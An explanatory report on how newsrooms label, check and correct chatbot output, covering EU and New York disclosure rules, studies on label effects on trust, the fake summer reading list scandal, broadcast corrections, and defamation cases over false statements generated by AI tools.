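Signatories to the EU's AI transparency code don't have to label everything. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exemption for reviewed text, which gives them little reason to sign. The European Commission lists several Lithuanian and Greek news outlets as signatories, including 15min, Delfi and Dimokratia, but not the German public broadcasters ZDF and DW. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that signing doesn't guarantee compliance, although organisations that don't sign may face closer scrutiny.

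The delay that EU lawmakers adopted in 2026 doesn't affect newsrooms' labels. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared on 24 July. The regulation gave the makers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. Viewers can't see those marks, so a broadcaster can't use them in place of a label. Text published before 2 August needs no label, but text generated before that date and published later does, unless it qualifies for the exemption.

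### New York's bill

New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026. According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), it has advanced further than any other state bill on AI in news. The first version, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025), also had sections on human oversight, workplace protections and telling news workers about AI, but only the labelling requirement for audiences survived.

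The final text in the New York State Senate's records covers news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". Such content would need a conspicuous notice at the top of the page, image or video. Radio broadcasts and podcasts would need a spoken notice "at the onset". Unlike the European guidelines, the text makes no provision for people who tune in later.

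The bill also exempts anything eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects only human authorship, so an article that a chatbot wrote alone would need a notice. An hour-long programme that people wrote and produced would probably be eligible as a whole, even if it included a chatbot's thirty-second answer. The need for a notice could then depend on whether a court treated the programme or the answer as the "content".

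Jon Schleuss leads the NewsGuild, a journalists' union that supports the bill. He told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their guidelines at will and nobody can enforce them. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected that the bill would force news organisations to publish the state's preferred message, and that a court could order an outlet to stop publishing. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, asked whether "substantially" would include help with research or grammar.

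The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* reports that the broadcasters still oppose the bill, although lawmakers removed the provisions the broadcasters considered most burdensome. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* argues that the burden would fall hardest on the smallest outlets.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that their information may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that Hochul thought that bill too broad because it covered artistic and expressive material that isn't meant to be factual. That objection hardly applies to the FAIR News Act, which covers only news, but like the vetoed bill, it would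 compel a notice, in this case from publishers. Hochul has signed a law requiring advertisers to label synthetic performers, though American courts give advertising less free-speech protection than journalism.

### Do labels lower trust?

Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon ran an early test of disclosure labels in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2023). They showed about 1,500 Americans AI-generated news articles, some labelled as such. On average, people found the labelled news less trustworthy, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The label seems to have changed what they thought of how the news was made.

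Most of the loss came from people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. This is uncomfortable for broadcasters, since these are probably their most loyal viewers. But the loss largely disappeared when the article also listed its sources.

*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made, Because They Assume Full AI Automation* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people think a headline was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants assumed that nobody had supervised the AI.

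When a programme demonstrates a chatbot inventing facts, many viewers will be more inclined to believe the reply if the label says only "AI-generated" than if it also says the reply is false.

Later studies had similar results. According to the review in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), people who saw headlines with a picture found them less credible when they were labelled as AI-generated, on both political and non-political subjects. The label made people less willing to share the headlines only if they were political. In another study, people trusted AI-generated news outlets less than trained journalists, and the difference was largest for political outlets. Political interviews and panels are also where presenters are likely to ask a chatbot for a quick definition.

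Some of the penalty comes from what a short label leaves out. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) draws on earlier research to recommend that a disclosure specify how, when and where AI was used. If readers assume that nobody checked the text, a newsroom that did check it should say so. Toff and Simon's source lists probably helped in a similar way, by giving readers something to check.

More detail may not help, though. Readers tend to prefer pictograms and explicit information about AI use, but that doesn't mean they trust a story more after reading the details. A label that lists six tools might reassure some readers and alarm others who had assumed there was only one.

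The experiments on articles and headlines also tested written labels on people who had agreed to take part in a study. Many people reading on a phone or listening to a kitchen radio won't notice a label. If a label lowered trust by six points among those who noticed it, and only a third of the audience noticed it, average trust would fall by two points. An outlet that moved its label to the foot of the page might see its trust scores recover only because fewer people knew about the AI.

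Lower trust isn't always a bad result. Chatbots often got the news wrong in the broadcasters' study, so it is sensible for people to become warier of unchecked answers. But the label lowers belief in true and false claims alike. If it cuts belief in a true headline from 70 to 65 per cent and in a false one from 40 to 35, people are no better at telling the two apart. They still need the newsroom to check which claims are true and tell them what it found.

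### Do labels punish honest outlets?

Editors who dislike labels can point to these experiments and argue that admitting chatbot use loses an outlet trust that a rival keeps by hiding it. The usual reply is that hidden use does far more damage when the audience finds out. *Ars Technica* and *Berlingske* both had to explain themselves in public, and an audience that has been misled may doubt even work that involved no AI.

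Whether that reply works depends on how often people discover hidden use. Suppose that an outlet loses one unit of trust each time it labels a chatbot's work and 30 each time people discover that it hid such work. An outlet that hides the work then loses less trust on average if people discover fewer than one use in 30. If they discover one in 100, an outlet that hides a chatbot's work every weekday has about a 92 per cent chance of being exposed at least once in a year of 250 weekdays. It can expect two or three discoveries and a loss of about 75 units, while an outlet that labels the same work loses 250.

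These figures are invented, and they assume that a second scandal is no worse than the first, which favors hiding. But they show that the risk of discovery may not be enough to keep a cynical publisher honest. The known cases came to light mainly because they involved false quotations, which someone could search for. A smooth, accurate paragraph of background leaves little trace, so outlets can expect to get away with hiding harmless uses.

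An outlet has more control over the size of the penalty for labeling. Toff and Simon's result suggests that providing the sources and a statement that someone checked the answer removes most of it. If so, the honest outlet in this example might lose 25 units in a year instead of 250 and come out ahead. It can also often avoid needing a label by verifying the claim and citing the source instead of the chatbot.

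Another reason for disclosure is that people trust an answer differently once they know a chatbot generated it. An outlet that hides this gets more trust than its audience would give if it knew. In a 2025 Trusting News report, cited by the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, more than 60 per cent of respondents thought news organisations should use AI only if they set clear ethical guidelines.

### Labelling a thirty-second answer

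The earlier radio item, in which a presenter asks a chatbot for three books by an editor who has never written one, can also be recorded for television. Suppose that ChatGPT generates three titles with a sentence or two about each. Read aloud, the answer lasts thirty seconds. (The answer and the details below are invented for illustration.)

The presenter introduces the chatbot's answer by saying, "This is ChatGPT, an AI. We asked it, once, for three books by our editor, who has never written one. All the books you'll hear about are invented." These 28 words take about nine seconds to say at an ordinary pace. They tell the audience which program is speaking, what it was asked, how many times it was asked, and what the newsroom found when it checked the answer.

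If the presenter labels a chatbot's list of nonexistent books only before and after it is read out, someone could cut out the thirty seconds in between and post them as a genuine list. A colleague therefore reads the chatbot's words, and the presenter interrupts after each title to say "There's no such book." The interruptions come about ten seconds apart and last a little over a second each, so any clip longer than about 13 seconds contains at least one complete correction.

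The caption stays on screen throughout and reads "AI answer from ChatGPT. These books do not exist." It has to be part of the picture, because a caption that the website adds separately disappears when someone copies the video. It is safer centred just below the top edge than in a corner, where it would be lost if the video were cropped to fit an upright phone screen. Cropping a widescreen picture this way, at full height, leaves only about 32 per cent of its width. Phone apps often cover the bottom of a video with buttons and text, and New York's bill would require the notice at the top.

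The caption also shows the many people who watch clips with the sound off that a chatbot is speaking. A radio programme has only the interruptions, so they matter more there.

The online note carries the rest:

"On 4 December 2026 at 9.40 a.m. we typed 'List three books by', followed by our editor's name, into ChatGPT (GPT-6.2 Astra, web search off). We asked once, in a new conversation. A colleague read the whole answer on air, and our presenter added the corrections. Our editor confirmed that they have written no books, and we found none of the titles in the national library's catalogue. We cannot see the instructions that OpenAI gives ChatGPT. The full text and a recording are below."

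A critic who sees the exact prompt can object that its wording implied the books existed, which makes the chatbot more likely to invent a list. The objection would be fair, and the programme could answer it by repeating the test with a neutral question, such as whether the editor has written any books.

These measures will not stop someone from deliberately editing out the corrections and cropping out the caption. If that happens, the programme or anyone else can reply by posting the recording that accompanies the note.

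If the presenter asks the question live, nobody knows how the chatbot will respond, so the producer prepares two captions. The second reads "AI answer from ChatGPT. Correct: our editor has written no books."

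## Responsibility, corrections and liability

A listener who doubts the programme's note about the invented books can write in, and a person there has to reply. This duty is editorial responsibility, which means that a named person or organisation answers for what was broadcast or published. A chatbot can generate an apology, even for a mistake it never made, but it can't take on this responsibility because it can't lose a broadcasting licence or change how the programme works. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* notes a similar difficulty in court. Defamation law measures fault by state of mind, which an algorithm lacks, so judges may look at how a company designed its model and whether it fixed reported errors.

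If a health phone-in had broadcast the mistaken advice on vaping that the BBC's testers got from Gemini, the presenter would answer for reading it out as advice, the producer for not checking it with the NHS, and the editor for letting a health programme take advice from a chatbot. One person's failure doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. A smoker who followed the advice shouldn't have to work out who made the mistake, so the broadcaster answers to the public for the whole error. Google is responsible for what Gemini generates, but the smoker never used Gemini or saw Google's warnings about it.

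Bought-in material adds suppliers to this chain, and each supplier gives the others a reason to assume that somebody else has done the checking.

### The summer reading list

In February 2025 the freelance writer Marco Buscaglia compiled a summer supplement called "Heat Index" for King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicator that sells the same material to many newspapers. He used AI and did not check its output. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed the supplement on 15 May and the *Chicago Sun-Times* on 18 May. Its reading list recommended 15 books by real authors, but ten of the books did not exist. The novelist Min Jin Lee had to say publicly that she had not written *Nightshade Market*. PEN America's *AI-Generated Fake Book Reflects Danger to Journalism* reports that another article quoted a Cornell University food anthropologist who does not appear in the university's staff directory.

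Nobody checked the 15 titles in the *Chicago Sun-Times* summer guide against a library catalogue, which would have taken perhaps a quarter of an hour. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes Victor Lim of Chicago Public Media, the non-profit that owns the newspaper, as saying that no one there had reviewed the section, or usually reviewed such inserts, because they came from a newspaper publisher and "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the paper's circulation department had made the deal to save money. Melissa Bell, the chief executive, listed her own quick approval of the deal among five human mistakes.

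King Features had a strict policy against creating content with AI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) describes the list as a serious breach of the *Inquirer*'s own policy too. Neither policy led anyone to check the supplement. A ban on AI depends on writers admitting that they use it, and Buscaglia had not told King Features that he did. Bauder's *Fictional fiction* (2025) reports that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing his material. The company's chief executive declined to comment when Ragan called.

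The *Inquirer*'s editor, Gabriel Escobar, stressed that news staff had not been involved, and the union at the *Sun-Times* made the same point about its members. This was fair to the journalists, who should not be blamed for pages they never saw. But the *Inquirer*'s name was on the cover, and readers cannot know which department bought which page. Bell did not use this defence. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes her apology, in which she wrote that "people made choices to allow this to happen" at every step.

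The *Sun-Times* then changed its policy on licensed material, which must now clearly state where it comes from, must not look like the newsroom's own work, and must be reviewed by a new standards team working with newsroom editors. Only the review would have caught the invented books, but it also takes the most staff time, and the paper had lost a fifth of its staff to buyouts two months earlier. The *Inquirer* said it was looking for ways to improve its vetting. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia and pointed to its existing AI policy.

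King Features told the *Inquirer* that a "handful" of publications had used the supplement, but told the Associated Press that only two had. The difference matters to readers of any other paper that printed it. Because a syndicator knows its customers, a contract can require it to warn all of them as soon as one finds an error. A newsroom should also check its suppliers' identities before publishing their work. Tobitt reports that the *Mississippi Free Press* ran an AI-written column by a fake author and grew suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match.

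### What a good correction contains

A good correction describes the error precisely enough for someone who half remembers it to recognise it, and then gives the true version. If a chatbot caused the error, the correction names the chatbot, because its use affects how far readers should trust the outlet's other work. The correction also explains how the error got past the outlet's checks.

A correction should say what else the outlet has reviewed, because a reporter who trusted a chatbot once has probably done so before, as Peter Vandermeersch had. It also has to reach the people who received the error.

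The table scores what five outlets told their readers.

| Outlet | Error and true version | AI named | How it got through | Other work reviewed | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sun-Times*, May 2025 | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more errors found | Website, social media |
| *Inquirer*, May 2025 | Both | Yes | Partly | Only what others had found | Website |
| Ars Technica, February 2026 | Error only; article withdrawn | Yes | Partly | Yes | Website |
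| *New York Times*, May 2026 | Both | Yes | Partly | No | Online article |
| *Berlingske*, May 2026 | Both | Yes | Partly | Yes, by an outside consultant | The article |

All five outlets acknowledged AI's role, which may have been the easiest admission to make. Most were less open about their own editing. They usually explained that a reporter or supplier had broken a rule, which does not explain why nobody noticed. The *Sun-Times* did best, though it took nine days to publish its full account. Bell's apology, at about 2,430 words, needed a correction because it misidentified the comics that the paper buys from King Features.

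Some outlets admit much less. Tobitt's round-up of AI mishaps includes a *Guardian* page where the only explanation is that the paper removed an article "for editorial reasons". A reader who had believed the article would not learn what was false or why. Readers of the uncorrected headlines about Grok's "apology" got no notice at all.

How quickly a newsroom corrects an error depends on whether anyone is watching for reports of it. A book blogger called Tina TBR pointed out the fake titles on Instagram at about dinnertime on Monday 19 May, but the *Sun-Times* missed the post. A follower reposted the list on Bluesky at 6:04 the next morning, an executive emailed Bell at 8:44, and the paper posted a first statement at 9:19. It took the paper about half a day to notice the problem and 35 minutes to respond. *The New York Times* was slow to correct the Poilievre quotation for a similar reason.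 An error-reporting address that several people check every day would have helped both papers.

### Reaching the viewers who saw the mistake

A website can attach a correction to the faulty article, where later readers will find it, but a broadcaster has to reach its original audience again. If a typical viewer of a weekday programme watches two editions in five, a single correction on a later day has a 40 per cent chance of reaching that viewer. Correcting the error on three separate days raises the chance to 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). Someone who watches only one edition in ten has a 27 per cent chance of seeing any of the three.

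The programme should repeat a serious correction in the same slot, preferably with the presenter who made the mistake. It also has to replace or label the item on its website and social media accounts, although it can't reach people who saw a copy that someone else posted.

The order of the sentences matters on air, because some people will hear only one of them. A correction that begins by repeating the error may mislead a new listener, so the true version should come first:

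"The NHS does recommend vaping to smokers who want to quit. On Tuesday we told you the opposite. We read out an answer from Google's Gemini, an AI chatbot, without checking it. We have since checked every chatbot answer we've used this year and found no other mistakes."

This takes about 17 seconds and contains everything in the list above except a full account of how the programme's checks failed, which can go online.

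An answer bot may give each wrong answer to only one person, so a notice on the home page will miss most of the people who received one. If the outlet logs conversations, it can find everyone who received the false answer and send them a correction the next time they open the app. It can do this only if it has told users that it keeps the log.

### What regulators require

In Britain, Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires broadcasters to report news "with due accuracy", where "due" means appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme. Broadcasters should normally acknowledge and correct significant news mistakes on air quickly, and schedule the correction at an appropriate time. A separate rule bars factual programmes and items from materially misleading the audience, and Ofcom applies it to content that misleads in a way that causes harm or offence.

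The vaping answer would fall under the accuracy rule in a news bulletin and the rule on misleading audiences in a consumer phone-in. Wrong health advice from a presenter could cause harm even if the presenter attributed it to Gemini. Neither rule mentions AI, but both apply to what the audience hears, whoever or whatever wrote it. Ofcom can fine a broadcaster and make it air a correction or a summary of Ofcom's findings. It can also treat a case as resolved, without recording a breach, if the broadcaster has put things right, so stations have a reason to correct errors before Ofcom orders them to.

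IPSO, which regulates most British newspapers, applies the accuracy clause of its Editors' Code in the same way. Steigenberger, in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, explains that the code covers all published content, whatever tools the publisher used, and that responsibility "always rests with the publisher". Under the clause, journalists must take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information, "including through misleading attribution", a phrase that closely fits invented quotations. Publishers must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence, so a small note on an inside page might not be enough for a false quotation in a front-page headline.

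The duty to "take care" lets IPSO examine a newspaper's process as well as the accuracy of what it published. A newspaper that can show who checked a claim and what they checked it against has a defence that a newspaper relying on a chatbot doesn't have.

The Press Council of South Africa's *Guidance note on Artificial Intelligence* takes the same position and adds that human "eyes and hands" must check any AI-generated material. The note is not binding, and nobody can bring a complaint under it. The council's Press Code still applies in full, so a reader could complain about a false statement that resulted from a missing check. A newspaper could therefore skip the checks and answer to the council only if it published an error.

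### Defamation, step by step

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Adams (2026), the judgment in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, sets out what a claimant in Delaware must show. The defendant must have published a damaging statement about the claimant to a third party who would understand it as damaging. The statement must also cause injury, although the law presumes injury for some kinds of accusation. Other American states and other countries have similar requirements, with important variations.

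Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google shows how these steps apply to a newsroom. The Minnesota solar company says that an AI Overview, the summary Google generates above its search results, stated that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that none of the pages Google cited contained that claim. Suppose a local radio presenter had read the Overview out. It named the company, and an accusation of cheating homeowners is clearly damaging. Thousands of listeners would have heard and understood it. If customers then cancelled, the company could show injury, as it has tried to do against Google. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who ended a $150,000 contract because of what Google had published.

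American law also requires the plaintiff to prove fault. A private person or company must usually prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

A person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally liable as if they had made it, even if they name the source, so a presenter's most likely defence, that the chatbot said it, will generally fail. Without this rule, anyone could spread a false accusation by starting with "I've heard that". *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the American law firm Haynes Boone, describes a hypothetical article that attributes one college football player's arrest to another with the same name. The wronged player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI platform together.

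Some American courts protect a newspaper that reprints a story from a reputable wire agency without any reason to doubt it, because small papers can't investigate every report from abroad. A newsroom might argue in its defence that it relied on a leading chatbot in the same way. But the protection depends on the agency's reputation for accuracy and on the lack of warning signs, and chatbot companies tell their users to check the answers.

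Negligence is therefore not hard to argue against a newsroom. In the leading American case against a chatbot maker, described below, the claimant lost partly because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Someone suing a radio station could show the jury the Associated Press's rule on unvetted chatbot output and, even more usefully, the station's own AI policy.

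Actual malice is harder to prove. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court required evidence that the publisher had serious doubts about the statement, so failing to investigate is not enough on its own. A presenter who naively trusts chatbots could therefore be safer against a senator's defamation claim than one who knows how often they invent things, which may seem perverse. However, the court said a jury may infer recklessness where a story rests entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, and a chatbot's unsupported accusation is a close equivalent.

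According to the Starbuck judgment, refusing to retract a false statement can support an inference of actual malice. An outlet that leaves a chatbot's false accusation online after the victim has written to it can therefore strengthen the victim's case.

English law is stricter about fault. Cochrane (2026), in *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century*, describes the case of a barrister who sued a newspaper over a story about an invented character who happened to share his name. In 1910 the House of Lords held that the publisher's intention didn't matter if reasonable readers would think the story referred to a real person. The ruling is relevant to chatbots because they invent people with ordinary names. The "Heat Index" supplement cited a Jennifer Campos, and according to a report quoted in Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025), the only person of that name on the University of Colorado's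 website was a student whose graduation it recorded. The supplement didn't accuse her of anything. If it had, the lack of any intention to refer to a real person would not have been much of a defence under the 1910 ruling.

A claimant in England must also show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. A publisher can defend itself by proving the statement true, or by showing that it concerned a matter of public interest and that the publisher reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Evidence of checks helps to show that this belief was reasonable. No British court had given judgment in a libel case about AI-generated content as of November 2025, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025).

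A news organisation may need to repeat a defamatory answer to report that a chatbot gave it. ABA Journal did this when it reported that ChatGPT "falsely said" a radio host had embezzled money, so readers learned of the accusation and that it was false in the same sentence. On air, the correction should be just as close to the accusation, because a clip that contains only the accusation could damage the person's reputation again.

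### Suing the company that made the chatbot

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, and it invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights commentator. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI, and he had no damages to recover.

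OpenAI's win against Walters is a poor precedent for newsrooms. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, explains that Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and recognised the accusation as false within 90 minutes. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm. If Riehl had broadcast the answer, many people would have heard it without the warnings, and from a journalist whose job is to check such claims. The warnings that helped OpenAI would have counted against Riehl, because they gave him reason to doubt the answer.

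Repeating the chatbot's warning may not protect a broadcaster, even if a presenter says "This comes from a chatbot and may be wrong" before reading out an accusation. The Georgia court relied on Riehl's experience as well as the warnings, and a radio audience includes people who have never used a chatbot. Tedone expects the Georgia court's reasoning to weaken as people come to trust AI more, and a German court has already rejected a similar argument.

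In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled that Google was directly responsible for AI Overviews that had linked two local publishers to fraud and subscription traps. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that Google argued users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges held that the Overview was a self-contained statement by Google, because it evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80 per cent of the costs. UTS (2026) describes the ruling as preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

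This is the most important of the rulings for a newsroom with an answer bot, because the bot also summarises sources in new words and publishes the result under the outlet's name. If other courts follow Munich, a link to the original article won't excuse a false summary of it.

American judges have let several claims against Google go further than Walters's did. The activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools generated about him between August and October 2025, including that he had a criminal record. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge distinguished it from Walters's, which the Georgia court had decided after the parties exchanged evidence. The judge also held that the effect of Google's warnings could wait for evidence. Starbuck also alleges that he told Google about the problem before any of the 22 statements appeared.

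The ruling could easily mislead a reporter about Starbuck's claim that Google's AI showed falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure he attributes to the AI itself. Google objected that he could not call the program a habitual liar and then rely on its output. The judge let the figure stand because, at that stage, Delaware courts ask only whether an allegation is possible. A newsroom needs evidence that the figure is true, and a chatbot's count of its own users is no better evidence than Grok's account of xAI's repairs, so the safest wording is that Starbuck alleges it.

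Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a similar case in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although Wikipedia's article did not say so. In September 2026 a federal judge let part of the case proceed, and in October Keene amended his suit to add statements from as late as that September. His allegations remain unproven.

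Wolf River may have the strongest claim, because it appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. It put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not rule on whether the Overview was defamatory.

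Even if these claimants win, a newsroom that repeated the same statements would gain little, because a second publisher is liable for its own publication whether or not the first is liable too. A company that only distributes an article can also be sued. MediaPost's *AI Garages* reports that the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued after his photograph mistakenly appeared with an AI-written story about another presenter facing trial for alleged sexual misconduct. A site called BNN Breaking produced the story, but Microsoft's MSN portal showed it to readers in Ireland.

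### Records worth keeping

Complaints often arrive weeks after a broadcast, so a newsroom should keep a record that includes the prompt, the chatbot's complete reply, the time, and the product's version and settings, even if it doesn't publish them in an online note. A screen recording is better than a screenshot because it shows whether the reporter steered the chatbot towards its answer earlier in the conversation.

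The most important record is of the checks made on the chatbot's answer. It should name the person who made them, the document or official they consulted, the time, and the editor who approved the item, and include a saved copy of any web page used. Without it, the file would show only that the chatbot produced the false statement, which doesn't help an outlet that broadcast it.

The cases against Google show why dates matter. Starbuck could tie each of the 22 statements to a specific day, which let him argue that Google had already received his warnings. For the period from February 2024 to July 2025, his complaint often lacked exact dates, and the judge noted that this made it unclear what false information, if any, Google's tools had generated then.

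Newsrooms should keep these files for longer than they keep recordings. British television stations must retain their output for 60 days and radio stations for 42, but a claimant in England normally has a year to sue for libel, and in some American states up to three. Keeping files carries a legal risk, because a court can order a newsroom to hand them over, and a log may show that nobody checked anything. Some lawyers will therefore prefer short files. But an outlet without records would still have to explain why it believed the claim, and would have only its staff's memories to rely on. The risk to confidential sources is more serious, and newsrooms should avoid it by keeping sources' names out of chatbots.

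A record can also prevent errors. If reporters put chatbot text in a different colour or a separate file as soon as they add it to their notes, they are less likely to mistake it for a quotation later.

### Dismissing the reporter or repairing the process

After an AI error, news organisations have often punished the person most directly involved. King Features dropped Buscaglia, the *Wisconsin State Journal* fired a journalist, and Benj Edwards lost his job at Ars Technica. *Berlingske* suspended a reporter but reinstated them after an outside review.

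The case for dismissal is serious. Quoting people accurately is a basic part of the job, and colleagues who check their work may resent an employer that excuses a reporter who didn't. Firing the reporter also shows the public that the outlet takes the error seriously, and it may make other reporters more careful.

Dismissing the reporter does little to prevent the next error, though. Suppose, using invented figures, that a newsroom has 40 reporters and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of publishing an unchecked chatbot error. It can expect two errors a year. Dismissing one reporter reduces that to 1.95. If that reporter was four times as risky as the others, the expected number falls from 2.15 to 1.95, or about 9 per cent. A check that catches half the errors reduces it to about one. Fear of dismissal would also lower the risk among the remaining reporters, but it would have to halve that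 risk to match the check.

Fear of being fired can also slow corrections. Reporters are usually the first to know that a quotation came from a chatbot, and they are less likely to tell an editor if the last person who did so was fired. Edwards explained his mistake in public, which helped readers understand what had happened. Another reporter in the same position might now say nothing and hope that nobody checks the quotation.

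Dismissal makes most sense for deception, such as lying to an editor about using AI, or for repeating the mistake after a warning. A reporter who made one careless error and reported it promptly is worth keeping, with closer checks for a while. In either case, the editor has to find out why nobody else checked the original source. At the *Sun-Times*, that inquiry led to the circulation department, which had no reporters.
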